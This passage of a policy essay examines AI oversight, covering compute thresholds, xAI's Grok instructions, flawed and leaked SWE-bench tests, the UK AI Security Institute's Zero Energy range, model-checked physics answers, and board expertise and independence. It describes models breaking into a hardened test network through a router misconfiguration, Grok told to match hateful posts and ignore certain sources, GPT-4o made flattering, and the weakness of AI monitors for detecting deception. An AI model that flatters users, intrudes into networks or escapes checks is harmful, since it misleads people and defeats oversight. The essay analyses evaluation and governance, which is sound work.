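That total is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's. Engineers can check such an estimate against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, they need about 110 days to reach the same total.

The rule is easy to misapply. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A lawyer who put the total parameter count into the formula would get 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and conclude that the model was far over the EU's threshold. The correct figure is about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a third of the threshold. Yet the model did about as well as GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests, so a leading model falls below the threshold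 even when the rule is applied correctly.

The measure has since become worse. Erben and colleagues point out that some models now gain much of their ability by computing for longer when answering a question, and that developers use models to generate training data for other models. Frequent updates also make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned that the threshold could quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

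It would be unfair to blame the weakness of the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold on legislators' ignorance. *Recital 111* of the Act justifies the measure by the state of the art when the Act took effect in August 2024. A month later, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model to reason at length before answering. Legislators also let the European Commission update the threshold and designate models that fall below it. The legal news service Out-Law reported that the Commission's AI Office has called training compute an "imperfect proxy". Erben and colleagues still thought it the best measure available before a model's release, but they recommended using it only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

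They also wrote that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, and that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had described its training methods in detail. So some of the knowledge that legislators needed in 2023 did not yet exist, and some of what they would need to revise the threshold has been held by companies that don't publish it.

### Grok's old instructions

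In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Late on 7 July, an update to the software around the model restored a set of old instructions. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging, so Grok tended to answer hateful posts in kind. xAI noticed the problem the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours.

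xAI's engineers found the responsible lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see what changes. They published their findings by the end of the week. People who could do that after the event could also have tried the update on a few dozen hostile posts beforehand, so xAI had the knowledge and failed to use it. The explanation also makes the episode sound more accidental than it was. The update may have revived the instructions by mistake, but somebody had once written them on purpose.

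This was Grok's third such failure within five months. In February, users noticed that someone had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review. The July fault came from a code change, which a review of instructions may not have covered. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI also had to change the instructions of its newest model, Grok 4, that month because it was searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

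An employee hired from OpenAI presumably understood what an instruction to a chatbot does. xAI lacked the routine checks of an ordinary software company, which tests a change, tries it on a small share of users and has a second person approve it.

Mistakes in training are harder to reverse because their effects end up in the model's weights. OpenAI made one when it used users' thumbs-up ratings as a reward, which probably made GPT-4o more flattering. Anthropic made another when it used poorly checked training environments. Machine-learning specialists made the relevant choices in both cases.

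### Tests that rejected correct answers

Measurement errors are especially hard to notice because a wrong score looks like any other score. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, gives a model the description of a real fault in an open-source program and uses hidden tests to check whether the model's repair works. Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three independently reviewing each one, and kept 500 as "SWE-bench Verified". OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* says the company wanted a version reliable enough for its safety framework, where it helps to track how well models can work on their own.

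In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test fails unless the model names a new function "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for work not specified in the description, such as repairs to two other faults.

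OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 82 problems are 59 per cent of the audited set but about 16 per cent of the full set. If nobody could fairly solve those 82 and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, compared with the 80.9 per cent the best model had reached.

The score also had an error in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because they were in its training data. While working on one, it recalled a setting that was in a program's release notes but not in the task. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the wording or the official solution of at least some problems. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record had risen in the previous six months. Because unfair tests lowered scores and leaked solutions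 raised them, a safety committee that distrusted the score would not have known whether it was too low or too high.

More machine-learning expertise in 2024 would probably not have prevented this. The reviewers were competent engineers who were looking for the kind of over-specific test that many of them missed. The later audit had twice as many reviewers for each problem and could start from a record of the problems a strong model kept failing. OpenAI had no such record in 2024 because its models were not yet good enough for their failures to be informative.

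### Is machine-learning knowledge what is scarce?

These cases suggest that the people who build and test models weren't missing machine-learning or measurement knowledge. xAI's engineers needed to test their changes, and OpenAI's benchmark needed more people to spend longer checking other people's work. The same kind of shortage had appeared in Anthropic's security work.

The claim is much stronger for people who read the results. A director who hears that a model scored 80.9 per cent won't think to ask whether solutions leaked into the training data unless they know this can happen. A legislator who reads "671 billion parameters" also needs some technical knowledge to know what to ask. Someone with interactional expertise could ask the right questions in both cases, so boards may lack that expertise more than they lack researchers.

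### A network its builders thought would hold

Testers are starting to lack the knowledge to test some abilities by themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests of this kind, the institute had deliberately left a way in for the model to find, but this time it did not. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

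Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login for the company's systems. It had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section. Nobody gave it hints or help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
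| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms that the models found routes the institute had not intentionally put there. According to the technical report that Zorz quotes, they formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its earlier tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

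A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be machines inside the network and reach protected systems without breaking into the outer ones first. This weakens the result as a measure of the models' ability, but it also shows specialists overlooking a hole in a network that they had designed carefully and had other specialists review.

Zero Energy was easier than a real target in other ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' password protections was off for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sensibly warns about headlines that compare the fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months the institute spent building the network. That comparison is little help in judging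 how human attackers would have done.

Testers still have hard problems to give models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks against current commercial software and hardware, also without any planted weakness, and GPT-6 Astra solved none at the "Elite" level. But Zero Energy has already lost much of its value as a measure, and the institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". When two models succeed every time, testers can compare their speed and cost, but they can't tell how much harder a network either could break into.

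### When the model corrects the examiner

In October 2026, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, collected from specialists in areas of physics from fluid flow to black holes. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. With access to the web and ordinary software tools, the model got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3.

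Astra's first mark was lower because the examiners had counted several more answers as wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and once these were corrected, all of Astra's answers to those problems were right.

The test was limited because each model took it only once and the problems required known techniques rather than new ideas. Without web access, Astra missed three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible to solve. The re-marking could also have missed some errors. If Astra and a specialist had both relied on the same faulty formula from an old paper, Astra's answer would still have counted as correct. The examiners compared only final numbers, and *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, cautions that a matching number does not show that the argument behind it is valid.

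Even so, the corrections change what a disagreement between an expert and a model means. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 4 per cent of the problems and a weak model is wrong on 20 per cent, that their errors are unrelated, and that they never make the same mistake. When they disagree, the model will be right about one time in seven, so the examiner can usually trust the key. If a stronger model is wrong on only 2 per cent, it will be right in two disagreements out of three, so the same key becomes a bad way to find the model's mistakes.

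Experts can still catch the errors of weaker models. Two that Chandra and colleagues tested applied formulas that hold in five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem, which a specialist would spot quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, which came second, made subtler errors. The 50 problems also covered such a broad range that the examiners doubted any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Checking one model's answers therefore took more than thirty people.

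This matters most when a company wants to rule something out. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* observes that models are rapidly overtaking the human experts used as a baseline. As long as the experts are clearly better than the model, their failure to find a way around a safeguard is decent evidence that the model won't find one either. Once the model is better, their failure is much weaker evidence, however distinguished they are. What they do find is still good evidence, so a virologist who recognises a dangerous answer is still right to raise the alarm.

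### Proof and AI assistance as substitutes

In mathematics, people can check work they might not have been able to produce. If someone writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so nobody needs to trust the author. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI solved it in 2026, and OpenAI released a formal proof of the result.

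Most safety claims, such as "this model will not help anyone to build a weapon", can't be written as theorems, but some parts of them can. An engineer could state that no machine outside a test network can pose as one inside it, and have software check the router's settings against that statement. This might have exposed the hole in Zero Energy, but only if someone had thought to write the statement. People also have to judge what a proved theorem means in practice, as the panel of cryptographers did with Anthropic's attack on lattices.

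AI can help people check more material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models for up to 15 rounds per problem to find out which had seen the benchmark's solutions. A second model judged the replies, and people reviewed the worst examples. In the physics test, an automated analysis found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute has used frontier models to look for faulty settings in its own research platform.

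This kind of help works because recognising a mistake is often much easier than finding it. The physicists had overlooked the errors in their own solutions, but could confirm them when they looked again after seeing Astra's answers. The same kind of help should work for a flawed test or an open network connection, which a competent person can verify in minutes once someone points it out.

An assistant's report that everything is fine is less useful than its report of a fault, because the assistant may have missed something. If it is closely related to the model under test, it may have the same blind spots, and its report is weak evidence about whether that model deceives people. A company can reduce this problem by using another developer's model and by planting known faults to see how many the assistant catches. An assistant that finds 45 of 50 planted faults probably catches about nine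 in ten faults of that kind. But people can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of, and Zero Energy's builders had apparently not thought of the entry points that the models found.

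## Do specialists decide better than generalists, and can they stay independent?

Once the evaluators have reported, someone has to vote on the release, and people who study oversight disagree about who that should be.

Some would give the votes to technical specialists, arguing that nobody can supervise work they don't understand. Fernandes and Fich (2009), in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, made this argument about banks, concluding that independence alone does not make a board effective and that directors monitor managers better if they have worked in the industry. The OpenAI Foundation gave a related reason for putting the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on its board and safety committee, saying it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", which is hard to do without understanding the reasons for them.

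Others prefer experienced generalists who take specialist advice. A hospital board can close a dangerous ward without a surgeon among its members, as long as good surgeons advise it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust follows this model. David Schizer, the governance expert in Elon Musk's lawsuit, reasoned similarly when he testified that he didn't need to understand AI to judge a chief executive who had misled his board.

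A third view, which Weinberg would have recognised, is that acceptable risk is a public question on which neither group has special authority. Some insiders agree, at least in part. Christiano wrote on joining OpenAI's board that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former judge who left the Trust for a job at Anthropic, said in a statement published by Anthropic that "democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances". But he may have meant that democratic countries should set the terms instead of rival countries, not that voters should set them instead of companies.

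No evidence could settle the third view, but the other two lead to different predictions about how well a board with specialists will perform. There are too few AI oversight bodies to test those predictions. Banks provide a better test because hundreds of them, with different boards, went through the same crisis.

### Financial experts on bank boards

After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many reformers blamed bank directors for not understanding what their banks were buying. By one count, only two of JP Morgan Chase's twelve independent directors at the start of the crisis were financial experts. Two groups of economists tested the reformers' idea on American banks and got opposite results.

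Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. The table uses figures from their 2010 working version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?*

| | Minton and colleagues | Fernandes and Fich |
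|---|---|---|
| Sample | 193 to 322 banks a year, 2003–2008, each with over $1 billion in assets | 398 banks, boards as of the end of 2006 |
| Measure of expertise | Share of independent directors with a background in finance | Average years that outside directors had spent in the financial sector |
| Typical level | 22% in 2003, 27% in 2008 | 8.8 years |
| Average change in share value, 2007–2008 | 40% fall | 40% fall |
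| Effect of one standard deviation more expertise | A further 5% fall | A return 4.1 percentage points better |

Both results have weak points. When Minton and colleagues also accounted for each bank's real estate loans and sources of funding, the effect disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger half of the banks. They also warned that banks that wanted to take more risk may have recruited more financial experts. Fernandes and Fich found that 4.7 per cent of the banks with less experienced boards failed, compared with 1 per cent of the others. With about 200 banks in each half, that is roughly nine failures against two, so a few different outcomes would have changed the result.

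Minton and colleagues thought the studies might disagree because they covered different banks, used different controls and measured expertise differently. The last difference seems especially important. Minton and colleagues counted accountants, finance professors, hedge fund managers and the finance chiefs of ordinary companies as experts, and only 12 per cent of their experts were commercial bankers. Fernandes and Fich counted years spent working for banks and holding companies or sitting on their boards. Someone with twenty years at banks has probably watched loans go bad, while a venture capitalist may know a lot about finance without having seen that happen. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, the lesson for AI is that expertise from a neighbouring field can do more harm than good.

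A third study, *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015), supports Minton and colleagues' findings. It examined 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better, and the economists suspected overconfidence was the reason.

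In a 2011 summary of their work, Minton and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts may accept more risk. Experts may be more comfortable with complex products because they know them well, or they may take more risk because it benefits shareholders. If a risky bank does well, its shareholders keep the profits, but if it collapses, deposit insurance or a government rescue covers some of the losses. A director who understands this and wants to enrich shareholders should therefore favour more risk. Consistent with this, the banks with more experts had somewhat better returns in 2006.

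The same reasoning applies to AI companies, perhaps more strongly, because most victims of a catastrophic release would own no shares in the company. A director who understood the model perfectly but worked only for investors might approve a release that the public would refuse. The comparison is weaker for public benefit corporations such as OpenAI, which must also weigh other interests. But knowledge helps directors pursue whatever goal they have, so an oversight body needs members with the right goal as well as the right knowledge. In Minton and colleagues' data, banks with a larger share of independent directors had less volatile share prices, while those with more financial experts had more volatile ones.

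### Disclose or explain

American law takes a mild approach to expertise on boards. Under the SEC (2003) rule, a listed company has to disclose whether its audit committee, which oversees the accounts, has at least one "financial expert". If it does, the company must name the expert and state whether that person is independent of management. A company can do without an expert, but it must then explain why, according to FindLaw's *Should I Accept that Invitation to be an Audit Committee Financial Expert?*

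A similar rule for AI would burden companies very little. Each developer would name the members of its oversight body who have built or tested models, defended computer systems or worked in the fields where harm could occur, and explain any gaps. OpenAI would have to explain its committee's gaps in biology and mental health, and Anthropic why the Trust has no machine-learning researcher. Google DeepMind and Meta would first have to say who makes the decisions. The mixed evidence from banks is a reason to prefer this kind of rule to reserving seats for specialists.

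The definition of an expert would need care. Perkins Coie's *Audit Committee Financial Expert Casts a Wide Net* explains that the SEC's definition of an audit committee financial expert is broad enough that venture capital investors and stock analysts may qualify. Under an equally broad definition, a company could present someone whose only relevant experience was investing in AI start-ups as its expert on AI safety.

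### Who saw AI progress coming?

Oversight bodies also have to judge what models will soon be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that provides a direct test of whether specialists are better at this. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

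| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on all four, though not well. A board would probably have made the same plans whether it heard "9 per cent" or "2 per cent" about the Olympiad. The four outcomes also share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one success than to four.

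The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Specialists also expected almost twice as much carbon capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. The climate and AI specialists were different people, but both expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which looks like insight in AI but enthusiasm in hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

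Pooling forecasts worked better than choosing between specialists and generalists. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. A safety committee could easily copy this by asking several specialists and several good forecasters for written estimates before any of them hears the others' views. Pooling would not have helped much with the Olympiad, because almost everyone was wrong and so the median was too.

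The tournament was also meant to show whose views on long-term danger deserve more trust, but so far it hasn't. Forecasters' accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Individual estimates of that risk can also change quickly. In September 2026 Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI at 4 per cent over the next year, and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable numbers. About ten weeks later he thought an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He had seen new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems, and a good forecaster should respond to new evidence. But the estimate changed too quickly for a committee to treat it as a stable measurement.

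### Machine-learning researchers who don't study safety

The term "AI expert" covers people who know very different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how familiar they were with eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The survey's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) For scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 58 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Even the alignment problem was unknown, or known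 only by name, to 33 per cent.

Some of this unfamiliarity arises because specialists often don't know one another's jargon. About 41 per cent were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard machine-learning topic. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, and 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. The sample is also small. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. Most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship programme.

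Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes partly from unfamiliarity with the research. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the worry may come first. The link is also weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

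Field also gave each respondent a randomly assigned passage to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not discuss existential risk. None of the passages clearly changed respondents' opinions. A short briefing paper may also fail to change a director's opinions, whether or not the director has a doctorate in machine learning.

A company could therefore appoint a famous machine-learning professor to its safety committee and still have no member who knows how safety evaluations go wrong. OpenAI's committee does not have this problem, because both of its machine-learning experts have worked on safety. A law that required only "an AI expert" would not prevent the problem at other companies.

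The evidence weighs against giving specialists every vote, but it also gives little support to bodies without specialists. A better arrangement would separate the factual findings from the final decision. Members with the relevant expertise would vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards work, and the company would publish any dissent. The whole body would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, within limits set by legislators. This would make it harder for specialists to present their own comfort with a risk as a finding about its size.

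### From overseer to employee and back

All this assumes that specialists will report what they find. Many of them have worked for the companies they oversee, or may want to.

Between leaving OpenAI's staff in 2021 and joining its board, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which the evaluator METR later split off. He also served on Anthropic's Trust, which he left in 2024 for the US government's testing centre. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, reports that he once shared a house with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Christiano has probably seen AI oversight from more positions than almost anyone, but he also has unusually many former colleagues whom his decisions could disappoint.

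The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations in his remaining government job as a senior technical adviser. The recusal from evaluations is important because it covers rivals' models. Without it, someone who helps oversee OpenAI could influence the government's tests of Claude or Gemini, or learn confidential details about them.

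But recusal prevents the small testing centre from using one of its best-known evaluators to evaluate anything. The scope of the recusal is also partly unclear. A general standard for testing AI models might suit OpenAI better than its rivals without mentioning any company, and reasonable people could disagree about whether advising on it is "OpenAI-related".

Some evidence suggests that joining OpenAI's board has not made Christiano timid. Constantin reports that in November Christiano publicly urged AI companies to pause work on better training algorithms until they can protect that work from theft. He estimated that fixing their security would take at least months and possibly a year. He also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. This is awkward for a company to hear from a member of its own safety committee. However,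 he was speaking as a private citizen, and the committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether he argues for the same thing there. He was also partly outside his field. An alignment researcher knows which algorithms are worth stealing, but Paul Nakasone, the former head of US Cyber Command, would be a better judge of how long it takes to protect them.

Cuéllar's move was simpler and in some ways more worrying. He became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to run Anthropic's policy work and government relations. If management can offer trustees senior jobs, a trustee who hopes for one has a reason not to choose directors who would challenge management. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted on such a motive, and he was an obvious candidate for the post, but future trustees now know that such a move is possible.

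Auditors face a stricter rule. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. Anthropic did not announce a comparable waiting period for Cuéllar.

Government officials have moved to the companies as well. Dean Ball, who helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026. Matt Clifford stepped down as chair of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in September and joined Anthropic, which Rishi Sunak also advises. Financial News reports concern that the companies are hiring such people to influence regulation. Moves from the companies to government get less criticism, and Britain's AI Security Institute would be much weaker without them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

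### One community and its funders

People who never change jobs may still share friends, funders and assumptions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that the overlapping groups concerned with AI safety have become a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

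Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might discover AI safety in a university reading group, get career advice from the same network, and later join an AI company or a policy organisation. Funding also helped the community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations before his exchange went bankrupt.

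*Epistemics*, a blog post critical of effective altruism, objects that such funding makes some views look more authoritative than they are. It cites institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and $1.5 million in prizes for short arguments about the risks of AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more gently that the field escaped academia's faults by building its own institutions, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths too.

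Shared values don't make a claim false. Virologists also train together, read the same journals and apply to the same funders. The practical problem is that agreement within a close group is worth less than it seems. If *n* advisers are equally reliable and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is *ρ*, their average is only as good as that of

$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

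fully independent advisers. With five advisers and a correlation of 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, the answer is about 1.5. With a hundred advisers it is still below 1.7. A committee that has heard from METR, Apollo Research and its own alignment team may therefore gain more from one sceptical statistician than from another alignment researcher.

The same caution applies to some of the evidence above. Forecasting is one of the four activities that Ahmed and colleagues describe, and an AI safety fellowship paid for Field's survey. These ties are no reason to distrust the numbers, but Field's suggestion that sceptics would worry more if they knew the research calls for caution, because people in the field would naturally expect that to be true.

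The community also tends to overlook harms that AI systems are already causing. Ahmed and colleagues note that people often contrast it with a separate "AI ethics" community, which concentrates on those harms. A safety committee drawn only from people who worry about catastrophe could easily be slow to consult experts on present harms, such as psychiatrists.

OpenAI has a different conflict of interest, a financial one. The foundation whose committee oversees safety also owns a large stake in the company, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes it as already making grants. A long delay that lowered the company's value would leave the foundation with less to give away, so committee members could feel pressure to avoid one even if they owned no shares. If the foundation became a major funder of AI safety research, many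 of the people best qualified to criticise OpenAI would depend on the company's success for their funding.

### Can anyone afford to exclude insiders?

The usual reply to these worries is that strict rules would leave nobody to do the work. *Field Building Analysis*, an online compilation, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them on technical work. Many of them have worked for an AI company, taken a grant from one of a few funders or lived with someone who has. A rule against all such ties would have kept Christiano off OpenAI's committee and Irving out of the British government. Their replacements would probably have had fewer conflicts of interest, but they would also have known less about what to ask.

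The reply is right about alignment and about how companies train their models, because people mostly learn those things inside the companies or close to them. It is much weaker for other kinds of expertise, since many psychiatrists, statisticians, network engineers and lawyers have never worked for an AI company. An oversight body could require complete independence for seats in those fields and accept disclosure and recusal for the few seats that need an insider.

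An oversight body can restrict its members' future jobs without losing much of their expertise. Specialists gain most of their knowledge from jobs they have already had, while much of the temptation to please a company comes from the prospect of working there next. A trustee or government evaluator could promise not to work for the companies they oversee for two years after leaving, and to sell any shares in them before starting. Some good candidates would refuse. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and a two-year ban is a lot to accept for one year of service, so the terms would probably have to be longer.
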